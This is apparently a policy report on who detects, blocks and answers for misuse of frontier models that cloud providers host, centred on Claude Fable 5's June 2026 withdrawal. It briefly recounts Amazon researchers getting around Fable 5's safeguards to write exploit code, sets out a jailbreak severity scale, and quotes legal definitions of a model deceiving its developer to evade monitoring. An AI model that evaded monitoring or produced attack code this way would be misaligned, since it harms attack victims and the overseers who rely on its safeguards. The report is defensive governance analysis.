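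The list covers distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. It also covers help with biological or offensive cyber weapons. Warnings about GTG-10007 would probably be covered, but the dating apps look harder to fit in, so companies that share evidence of ordinary fraud might be no safer than before.

The bill also protects coordinated delays in releasing models, which are more contentious. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* covers a request for a broad exemption that would let companies slow development together. The administration's hostility to that request doesn't mean it opposes sharing threat indicators, and in April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

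Even if competition law changed, AWS and Microsoft would still have to keep their promises not to share customers' prompts with OpenAI. A bank with accounts on both clouds might also object if AWS told Microsoft that the bank was a customer, or how often the bank's staff set off a classifier.

Just Security cites a think tank's proposal that companies exchange account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from text, and the same text always produces the same code. Two companies could therefore find a prompt they had both received without showing each other the words. This would work well for detecting Alibaba's campaign, which inserted a fixed prompt into every request. Hashing protects payment card numbers less well, because they follow a known format and a computer can hash every possible number until it finds a match. Private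 set intersection, a safer technique, lets two companies learn which entries their lists share without revealing the others.

Trade secrets limit what cloud providers and developers tell each other. Cloud providers don't want rivals to know which customers use which models, and developers don't want to disclose exactly how their classifiers work. An alert containing only a category, a date and a coded identifier avoids most of this disclosure, but the company receiving it can't judge how reliable it is. Providers could help by reporting what percentage of their past alerts were correct.

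Sharing information with governments raises separate difficulties. Meserole asked for guidance on export-control and competition law, and on when the public could obtain sensitive information that a company had volunteered to an agency.

### Identity checks and monitoring by clouds

Cloud providers could collect better evidence. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider three methods: checking customers' identities, screening content for selected kinds of misuse, and looking for unusual computing patterns. They find the methods most promising in combination, but acknowledge that nobody has studied their commercial, technical and legal feasibility in depth.

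Banks check their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. Earlier proposals applied these rules to companies that rent computing to train AI models. Ansari explains that the use of a finished model is harder to police because software may send it enormous numbers of small requests, whereas training customers are usually large, easy to identify and committed to long jobs. Critics cited by Goemans and colleagues also consider such rules incompatible with privacy law.

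Even thorough identity checks wouldn't reveal that one person had sent all 45 requests unless the three providers compared results. Each could inspect the same passport and still count only 15. Anthropic's programme for security professionals partly avoids this, because applicants link their cloud accounts to a single application. For everyone else, checking only suspicious accounts would be less intrusive than checking all of them. Anthropic already checks accounts that show signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those that fail. On Bedrock, AWS would have to start the check.

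Screening content lets a host leave most customers' records alone. Goemans and colleagues suggest software that keeps and inspects particular logs only after a highly precise classifier detects a danger such as work on a pathogen. That would help with plainly dangerous requests but not with distillation, where each prompt may be harmless. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards looks for patterns, but it may not be able to compare activity across customers, let alone across clouds.

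Patterns of computing are useful for detecting misuse that involves many requests. Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which might stand out even if split between several providers. An actor who sent only 15 suspicious requests to each cloud would use almost no computing. Goemans and colleagues doubt that even demanding misuse, such as searching software for flaws, will always look unusual to a cloud provider.

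They propose that a classifier's warning combined with a spike in computing should justify opening selected logs, unless the activity fits a verified customer's known work. The same rule could govern matches between clouds. Each provider would submit coded identifiers for accounts above a low threshold to a neutral body, which would report only the matches. Each provider would then review its own records, so no company would have to hand over prompts. The FMF has the right members to set this up for the three large clouds, but many smaller sellers of AI models don't belong to it.

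The companies could try the method first on accounts they have already banned for serious misuse. Comparing coded payment and registration details would show how many of those customers also had accounts on other clouds, and how many of the matches were mistakes. It would also help show how much distillers used third-party clouds, since Anthropic's February report established only that they used them.

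## Blocking accounts, updating safeguards and withdrawing a model

When a company confirms that a customer is misusing a model, whoever controls the customer's account can block the account. If the problem is a flaw in the model or its safeguards, other customers can exploit it too, so the developer also has to change a classifier, replace the model version or take the model off sale. The table compares who can act when Anthropic runs Claude itself and when AWS runs it on Bedrock.

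| Step | Anthropic runs Claude | AWS runs Claude on Bedrock | Delay on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the misuse | Anthropic, if it holds the prompts | AWS for Fable; for most other Claude models there is no stored text to read | Not public |
| Block the account | Anthropic, or the cloud provider that handles the billing | AWS | Not public |
| Warn other platforms | Anthropic | AWS about the account; Anthropic about what it finds elsewhere | Not public |
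| Change a classifier | Anthropic | Anthropic can write it, but AWS has to install it | Up to 18 days to write one in June 2026; installation time not public |
| Replace the version | Anthropic releases it and customers switch | AWS also has to add it before customers can switch | One to three months' notice in routine retirements elsewhere |
| Withdraw the model | Anthropic | AWS, at Anthropic's request | About four hours from a government order to AWS's notice |

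### Confirming misuse and blocking the account

In the earlier example of the hospital's stolen key, AWS has no stored prompts that could confirm the misuse, so its staff would have to ask the hospital or act on whatever their automated checks had found.

The hospital has the most precise remedy, which is to revoke the stolen key. The thief then loses access while the hospital's other software keeps writing discharge summaries. If AWS suspends the whole account, the summaries stop too, so acting on a false alarm could disrupt patient care. If the host can tell which key sent the requests, it could pause that key for a few hours while the customer checks.

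### Agreeing how serious a flaw is

The other companies that sell the model need a warning too. If the warning concerns a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, they also need to know how urgently to respond. In June 2026, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were drafting a common scale for this, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

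- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

If a single prompt posted on a public forum made a model write working attacks on many kinds of software, it would score high on all four. A technique that took an expert days of prompting and produced only what free tools already provide would score low.

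For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A team will monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The promise doesn't set a deadline for confirming the severity or finishing the work, or commit AWS or Google to a deadline for installing the mitigations on the versions of Claude they run.

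### Changing a classifier

A classifier is separate from the model's weights, so a developer can replace it without retraining the model. Anthropic did this twice for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, once to block more requests and once to block fewer.

In June, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier after Amazon researchers found a way around the existing one. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic already sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a small jailbreak is likely to reach only harmless material. This safety margin is wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model.

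The August change narrowed this margin for biology. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and had a weaker model answer them. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define forbidden content, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85% across the company's "product surfaces".

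Anthropic didn't announce when the biology update would reach Bedrock or Google Cloud. If AWS installed it late, a doctor using Fable through Bedrock would have had more questions blocked than a colleague using Anthropic's own service, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. A delay in tightening a classifier is worse, because attackers can move to whichever platform still runs the old version. In June, Fable was already unavailable everywhere, so this problem could have arisen only when it went back on sale.

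Some controls run on the customer's side, where neither the developer nor the cloud provider can update them alone. In July, Google disclosed a security flaw in the code that its Agent Studio tool had generated for customers' web applications. Anyone who had created an application before July 1 had to regenerate and redeploy the code, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026). Companies on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can control its coding agent, Claude Code, through server-managed settings, but in July Anthropic listed these as unavailable through any of the clouds. A bank using Claude Code through Bedrock would have had to put a new settings file on its programmers' machines to tighten its rules for the agent.

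### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Version pinning means a customer's software always calls the same version of a model. If the bank's assistant sends its requests to `anthropic.claude-fable-5`, it keeps getting Fable 5 after Fable 5.1 comes out. The bank may want this because it has tested the assistant on Fable 5, and a newer version might summarise loan files differently.

Pinning a model version keeps the weights unchanged, but the classifiers around them can still change. Fable 5 kept its name when it returned with the new cybersecurity classifier, so customers got the classifier without having to select a new version. If a flaw is in the weights, for instance because training left the model too willing to help with a particular kind of attack, the developer can use a classifier to block some of the resulting misuse, but to remove the flaw it has to release a new version and get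 customers to switch.

Customers usually get weeks or months to do that. A seller that announces a retirement date is in effect promising that the old version will work until then. The notices below all concern routine retirements. They come from Google Cloud and from GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary whose Copilot coding assistant offers models from several developers.

| Seller | What it retired | Notice given in 2026 | Retirement date | Days |
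|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 | July 31 | September 1 | 32 |
| Google Cloud | Grok 4.1 models | July 8 | August 20 | 43 |
| Google Cloud | Two preview versions of Gemini image models | May 28 | July 17 | 50 |
| Google Cloud | 16 open-model endpoints | July 21 | October 21 | 92 |

Suppose a developer found a flaw in a model's weights and gave customers 92 days' notice before retiring it. The flawed version would still handle 46 days' worth of normal traffic if customers switched to the new version at a steady rate, and 92 days' worth if they all waited until the last day. After the retirement date, the seller can force the change. Google warned customers that calls to Grok 4.1 would return an error after that date.

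Commercial promises can keep an old version available for longer. GitHub (2026) retired Claude Sonnet 4.6 for most Copilot users on September 1 but kept it for individual subscribers on annual plans. A model that one seller has retired may also remain on sale elsewhere. On October 7, Amazon listed 16 Claude versions for Bedrock, including all three that Copilot had dropped five weeks earlier. Some customers may not have been able to call every listed version, but a developer replacing a flawed model would have to check whether other sellers still offered it.

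One model can also depend on another. Opus 4.8 answered requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. If Anthropic had needed to withdraw Opus 4.8 urgently, it would also have had to give Fable 5 a different fallback or let those requests fail.

The routine notices contain nothing about emergencies. Contracts may let a developer or cloud provider skip the notice period when a model is dangerous, but the best public evidence that sellers can act faster is what happened to Fable 5 in June.

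### Why Fable 5 went offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was open only to a small group of trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes the order as an export control directive from the Commerce Department.

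The government ordered that foreign nationals lose access to the models. Anthropic chose to shut them down for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they sent requests. Its other models stayed on sale.

Amazon had helped to prompt this. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to senior officials. The same reports mention fears about unauthorised Chinese access. A cloud provider can therefore influence whether a model stays on sale by going to the government, even where its contract gives it no say.

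Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code. The jailbreak would get a low score for how much it added to existing tools under the scale Anthropic was drafting with the cloud providers. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

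On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Anthropic had already chosen Mythos customers individually, which presumably made it easier to restore access to only some of them. It couldn't do that with Fable 5, which had a much larger and mostly unvetted user base. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable had been offline for nearly three weeks.

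### How each platform followed

The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), four hours ahead of US Eastern time in June. Most mark when companies posted notices, so they don't show exactly when a model stopped answering.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, 21:21 | Anthropic receives the order | 0 |
| June 13, 00:50 | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models | 3 hours 29 minutes |
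| June 13, 01:26 | AWS posts a notice covering all users in all regions | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| June 13, 08:25 | Netlify, a web-hosting company, reports that calls to Fable are failing | 11 hours 4 minutes |
| July 1, 06:50 | A customer's test call to Fable on Bedrock succeeds | More than 18 days |

IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves Anthropic's notice, and a record from Pingoru (2026), another service that tracks outages, preserves AWS's. AWS told customers that "Anthropic has asked us to revoke access", which Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* also reported. AWS was therefore willing to withdraw a model from every Bedrock customer at Anthropic's request, on a Friday night and without the usual notice.

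A government order backed that request, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses had probably come to rely on it. AWS might hesitate if Anthropic asked it to withdraw a two-year-old model based on Anthropic's own safety tests.

Companies further down the chain also had to stop offering the model. GitHub (2026) announced on June 12 that it had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot. Netlify, whose customers reach models through its AI Gateway, notified them about seven hours after AWS posted its own notice, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Their calls may have been failing for much of that time, so the delay was probably in telling customers rather than in stopping the model.

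There is less evidence for the other two clouds. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the launch of Fable 5 on June 9, but not its suspension or return. For Microsoft's Foundry, the evidence is an article in a trade publication, The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), which lists Foundry among the services that lost the model at once. On June 30, Anthropic promised to "re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry," which implies that Fable had been off on all three, but it is not known how quickly Google and Microsoft acted.

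Fable 5 came back unevenly, even within Bedrock. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, tried several routes on the afternoon of July 1 in Japan, before 3 a.m. on the US east coast. Its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that calls routed within the United States worked, but calls from Virginia through the global route returned a server error each time. On Mantle, Bedrock's newer engine, calls failed in all five regions tested with an error that the model did not exist, although AWS had offered Fable 5 through Mantle at launch.

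A call from Tokyo failed for a different reason. The account's data retention setting didn't permit Fable. AWS applies that setting separately in each region, so the tester may not have changed it in Tokyo. To a customer, a wrong setting and a withdrawn model can look much the same. Classmethod sent only a harmless greeting, so its test could not show whether the new classifier was running.

GitHub (2026) announced later on July 1 that Fable 5 was available in Copilot again.

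### A drill for withdrawing a model everywhere

An auditor or insurer could test whether a developer can withdraw a model from every platform. The developer would have to cooperate, since an outsider can't order a withdrawal. The developer could put a harmless older model on sale under a new name on every platform, then withdraw it a month later without warning its distributors. The best time would be a Friday evening, because fewer staff are at work then and the June order also arrived on a Friday evening.

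Before the drill, the tester needs a list of every route to the model. For Claude, that means both Bedrock engines in every region, Claude Platform on AWS, both versions on Google Cloud, both hosting options on Foundry, and resellers such as GitHub and Netlify. If the developer offers the model in AI Factories, a customer there would have to run the test. The tester should draw up this list independently and compare it with the developer's to find any platforms the developer has forgotten.

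The tester then opens ordinary customer accounts and sends a short, harmless request through each route every five minutes, starting a day before the withdrawal. Every route must work before the withdrawal, because a request that fails due to a wrong retention setting would look like a successful withdrawal. The tester should identify the model from the technical details of the response, not by asking it. When Classmethod asked Fable 5 to confirm its model name, the model replied only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic.

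The time limit starts when the developer decides to withdraw the model. Four hours is reasonable, since AWS posted its notice about four hours after the June order.

| What to time | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| How long each host takes to confirm that it has received the request | A host doesn't reply within an hour, or the developer has no emergency contact there |
| When each route gives its last answer from the withdrawn model | Any route still answers after four hours, including for customers who pinned the version |
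| When each seller tells its customers | A seller's customers have no notice after four hours |
| Whether any route starts working again during the following week | The model answers anywhere without the developer's approval |
| When each route returns, if the developer puts the model back with a changed classifier | A route returns without the new classifier |

The last test needs a prompt that the old classifier allows and the new one blocks. The developer can choose a harmless phrase, so nobody has to send a real jailbreak to a dozen platforms.

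The tester should rely on these requests rather than status pages, because AWS and Netlify both closed their incident notices while Fable 5 was still off. Pingoru's record gives end dates of June 16 for AWS's incident and June 15 for Netlify's, but the model did not return until July.

If a developer refuses to take part, an outsider can run a weaker version of the drill by sending requests through every route as the next scheduled retirement date passes. The sellers will have had weeks to prepare, so success would be little evidence that they could withdraw a model in an emergency. But if a platform still serves the model after that platform's own retirement date, the developer and the host have failed at something easier than an emergency withdrawal.

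## Assigning responsibility in law and contract

Suspending an account or withdrawing a model limits further harm, but someone may also have to report the incident to a government, and the victims will want compensation. The main laws on frontier AI require the developer to report, even when a cloud provider runs the model and holds the only records. None of them requires the provider to tell the developer what it has seen.

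### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Because this threshold is based on computing rather than ability, the law does not cover a capable model that took less computing to train. Most of its duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. MultiState (2025), which follows state legislation, called SB 53 the first of its kind because it regulates the companies that build models instead of the businesses that use them.

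The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, which Anthropic and AWS both do with Claude on Bedrock. But its deployment duties apply only to "frontier developers", and AWS did not train Claude.

Google trains Gemini and also hosts Claude. If Gemini is above the threshold, Google must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". "Its" most naturally refers to the models Google trained, so Google would have to report an incident involving Gemini but not one involving Claude on the same platform. The law doesn't define "its", though, and a regulator could try a broader reading.

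A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover. They include how the developer responds to incidents, but not how it supervises companies that host its models. The security topic covers only unreleased weights, so Anthropic doesn't have to explain how it protects the copies of released models in AWS's and Google's data centres.

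The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

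A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

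The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its definitions are nearly the same as California's, so it too binds the developer. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, according to the New York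 State Senate's *S. 8828*. Penalties for violations after the first can reach $3 million.

A New York disclosure rule might affect cloud providers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office can fine "any person" $1,000 a day for doing any of these things without a current statement. AWS arguably operates Claude when it serves customers in New York. But the developer is responsible for filing, so AWS is probably safe as long as Anthropic has filed.

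Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

No federal law had overridden these statutes by early December 2026. In June, two House members from different parties released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also extend the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information through fiscal 2035. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing after the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible. If Congress passes one, SB 53 will not apply where the federal law preempts it.

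### When the cloud provider sees the incident first

Both states' deadlines depend on what the developer knows. If AWS finds evidence of an attack in its records of Fable traffic and doesn't tell Anthropic, Anthropic's 15-day period in California doesn't begin. It might begin weeks later, when Anthropic's staff learn of the attack from a news report.

Developers have a small reason not to arrange for every host to send them alerts, because doing so brings reporting duties they would otherwise avoid. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could remove this incentive by requiring developers to get incident reports from their hosts.

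When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she described an agreed change for models that an unaffiliated company had modified. The change would let the developer's report describe the limits of what the developer knew, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text has no such clause, but it does let a developer correct a report later and argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

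California and New York accept incident reports from members of the public, so a cloud provider may report voluntarily. AWS could also warn Anthropic without sharing customers' prompts, which it has promised to keep from developers. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A distribution contract could require the host to send the developer these details within 24 hours of discovering an incident. If the details were enough to show that an incident had probably occurred, the developer would then have 72 hours to report it to New York, so the state would receive the report within about four days of the host's discovery.

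### The EU's rules for developers

The EU AI Act also assigns responsibility first to the developer, which it calls the "provider". An organisation that uses AI in its work is a "deployer". The duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025, as Wang notes in *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026). Hosting Claude under Anthropic's name doesn't make AWS its provider.

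Developers of models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing those risks, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In the version published in July 2025, deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The time runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. Developers must also make it easy for other companies to report incidents to them, but the code doesn't oblige cloud providers to report any.

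The bank has its own duties if it uses Claude for something the Act treats as high-risk, such as assessing whether people are creditworthy. It must monitor how the system works, keep logs and assign people to oversee it.

California and the EU rely heavily on frameworks that developers write themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company's practice could be better or worse.

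California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so vague promises in that framework matter. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. If OpenAI's framework stated that every host must report incidents to OpenAI within a day, the attorney general would have a definite commitment to enforce.

### The White House accord

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the Trump administration. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, in a system where developers regulate themselves. The White House's December announcement lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

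*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that that announcement added dates. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no set date to finish.

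Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six. An auditor that Anthropic hires can examine the services Anthropic runs, but it would need AWS's permission to inspect the safeguards on Bedrock. The gap in audit access is wider for OpenAI, because Microsoft and Amazon run its two established cloud channels.

Google signed the commitments, but the published text doesn't specify whether they cover models a company hosts as well as those it trains. If Google's auditor looks only at Gemini, and Anthropic's auditor can't access Google's systems, nobody will audit the Google-managed version of Claude.

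A developer could solve this by requiring each host to admit its auditor. It should also be careful how it describes the audit, even if the audit is voluntary. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that advertised an audit of its safeguards "on every platform", knowing that the auditor had never examined Bedrock, might break that rule.

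| Rule | Who is bound when AWS hosts Claude | In effect | Time to report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Anthropic | January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Anthropic; AWS possibly, if Anthropic has filed no disclosure statement | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
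| EU AI Act and code of practice | Anthropic; the customer too, for high-risk uses | August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models | Two to 15 days under the code |
| White House accord | Anthropic, voluntarily | First deadlines on December 31, 2026 | None announced |

### Who pays, and who answers for the data

These laws don't determine who compensates a victim. Private parties can't sue under New York's RAISE Act, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's law. Both laws leave other legal remedies in place. A company that lost money in an attack carried out with Claude would therefore have to rely on ordinary law, most likely by arguing that the bank, AWS or Anthropic had been negligent.

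Contracts determine who bears the cost of such a lawsuit, but they can't prevent it, because the victim never signed them. An indemnity, for example, is a promise to cover another company's losses if a third party sues that company.

The published terms put much of the responsibility on the customer. AWS holds a customer, such as a bank, responsible for what its end users send, and OpenAI's addendum for cybersecurity models removes the usual limit on a customer's liability. This is reasonable when a bank's own employee misuses a model, since the bank hired the employee and set the permissions. It is harder to justify if the host's classifiers flagged the account for two weeks and nobody acted.

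The distribution contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether AWS would have to compensate Anthropic for an attack that AWS failed to stop. A sensible contract would make each company pay for failures in the safeguards it runs. Anthropic would be responsible for a classifier that didn't work, and AWS for one it failed to install by the agreed date.

Responsibility for personal data also depends on the platform. On Foundry, Anthropic's agreement covers prompts and answers, while Microsoft's covers identity, billing and other account data. The Microsoft moderator who answered Meyer added that the commercial agreements between the two companies might contain further provisions that are not public. On Bedrock, AWS handles both kinds of data.

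This determines who has to tell the bank about a leak. Under the EU's data protection law, a company that processes personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. If prompts leaked from Foundry, Anthropic would have to tell the bank. If they leaked from Bedrock, AWS would have to tell the bank, but it wouldn't have to tell Anthropic.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different way to assign liability for misuse. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, victims could not sue a certified developer for harm caused by its customers' misuse. Ball wants this protection to encourage work he thinks only a developer can lead, including monitoring for illicit requests.

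Claude on Bedrock is a counterexample, since AWS leads the monitoring there. Under Ball's plan, Anthropic could earn its certificate by monitoring its own service well and then be protected from a lawsuit over an attack that AWS missed. The victim could still sue AWS or the bank, but Anthropic would have less reason to make sure that AWS monitored well. The plan would work better if the private bodies certified each hosted version of a model separately.

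### Whether the developer or the deployer should have the last word

Wang compares two views of who should have final authority over what AI does inside an organisation, and favours the deployer, which is the bank in the running example. The paper recommends a system Wang introduced in earlier work for approving and recording agents' actions.

The case for the developer goes as follows:

- Some misuse of frontier models could do enormous harm that nobody could undo.
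- Preventing it requires knowing what a model can do and how its safeguards fail.
- The developer learns this before anyone else, because it trains and tests the model.
- Whoever can recognise such a danger first should be able to stop the use of the model.

Wang finds this view in the writing of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In June 2026 Amodei argued that frontier models should be tested and audited, and that unsafe releases should be blocked or reversed. His argument is about which models go on sale, and it doesn't imply that Anthropic should control what a bank does with one.

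The main objection is that the developer knows the model but not the situation in which it is used. Suppose the bank's agent is about to send a client's file to an outside law firm. The right choice depends on whether the bank has approved the firm, whether the receiving account belongs to the firm or to one of its lawyers personally, and who at the bank signed off. Anthropic knows none of this, and if the agent runs on Bedrock, Anthropic doesn't see the request either. The bank, not Anthropic, would also have to answer to the client for a mistake. Wang calls this problem "authority without consequence".

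A defender of the developer can reply that deciding whether a model is safe to sell, or which requests its classifiers should block, doesn't require judging individual transfers. The bank is badly placed to make those decisions because it can't readily test whether a model would help someone design a pathogen, and it can't see an attack spread across a hundred other customers. Wang concedes this and would let the developer decide whether to release a model and how to control access to its most dangerous capabilities.

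The case for the deployer rests on different premises:

- Most of what an agent does at a company is routine, and whether it is acceptable depends on the company's own rules, contracts and approvals.
- The deployer knows these and controls the agent's permissions.
- The deployer bears the legal and commercial consequences when an action goes wrong.
- The final decision should belong to whoever knows the relevant facts and answers for the result.

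Wang supports this by comparing public frameworks from five jurisdictions. The frameworks from Singapore, Japan and the US standards agency NIST put most responsibility on the organisations that use AI, while the EU's puts more on developers and Canada's falls in between. But much of the material that makes the organisations using AI responsible is voluntary guidance, and the comparison leaves out California and New York. Governments that have imposed binding duties for frontier models have mostly imposed them on developers.

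Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Wang takes this as a reason to give the chiefs' companies more control, but it could equally be a reason to hold developers and cloud providers accountable for the parts they run.

The premise about consequences is the weakest. If the bank's agent damages a supplier's network, the supplier suffers first. The bank may never pay for the damage, and may be unable to if it runs to billions of dollars. A deployer that doesn't bear the cost has less reason to be careful.

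A supporter of the deployer can reply that courts and insurers can make the bank bear more of the cost. Wang also accepts that developers should set minimum safeguards, which deployers would add to but could not remove. This works in the law firm example, where the bank can require a person to approve the transfer, but not when someone else is using the bank's account without its knowledge.

Each company should make the decisions it has the knowledge to make. The developer should decide whether a model is on sale and what its minimum safeguards are, and the deployer should decide what the model may do in its own systems. When they disagree, the stricter decision should apply.

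Neither view gives the cloud provider much of a role, although on Bedrock, AWS has to carry out both companies' decisions and may be the only company able to see an attack as it happens.

### Stolen bank credentials used against another company

Suppose a thief steals a long-lived key that one of the bank's programmers uses to call Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock. The bank has accepted 30-day retention and review by AWS. Over the following week, the thief uses Claude to break into a payroll company that has no connection to the bank.

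On day 4, AWS's monitoring flags the account. On day 6, a reviewer at AWS reads the records, confirms that the requests are part of an attack and emails the bank. The bank revokes the key on day 7. On day 12, the payroll company discovers that someone has copied its clients' salary records. The company estimates its losses at $30 million.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
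| Bank | Nothing until AWS's email on day 6, unless it was watching its own logs | Used keys that expire quickly, accepted calls only from its own network, looked for unusual activity |
| AWS | That the account was suspicious on day 4, and that an attack was under way on day 6 | Paused the key on day 4, warned the payroll company on day 6 |
| Anthropic | Nothing, unless AWS or an investigator told it | Trained the model and its classifiers to block more of the requests |
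| Payroll company | Nothing until day 12 | Fixed the flaw the thief used, noticed the intrusion sooner |

AWS had the best chance to limit the damage. Pausing the key on day 4 would have caused the bank some inconvenience if the flag had been a false alarm, but it would have ended the thief's use of Claude three days earlier. Anthropic could have done little by then, because it couldn't see the account.

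Nobody has to report this attack under SB 53, even if Fable 5.2 is above the computing threshold. The thief stole a key to use the model but never had its weights. The model didn't deceive Anthropic, nobody was hurt, and $30 million is far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act uses the same definitions, so nobody would have to report the attack in New York in 2027 either.

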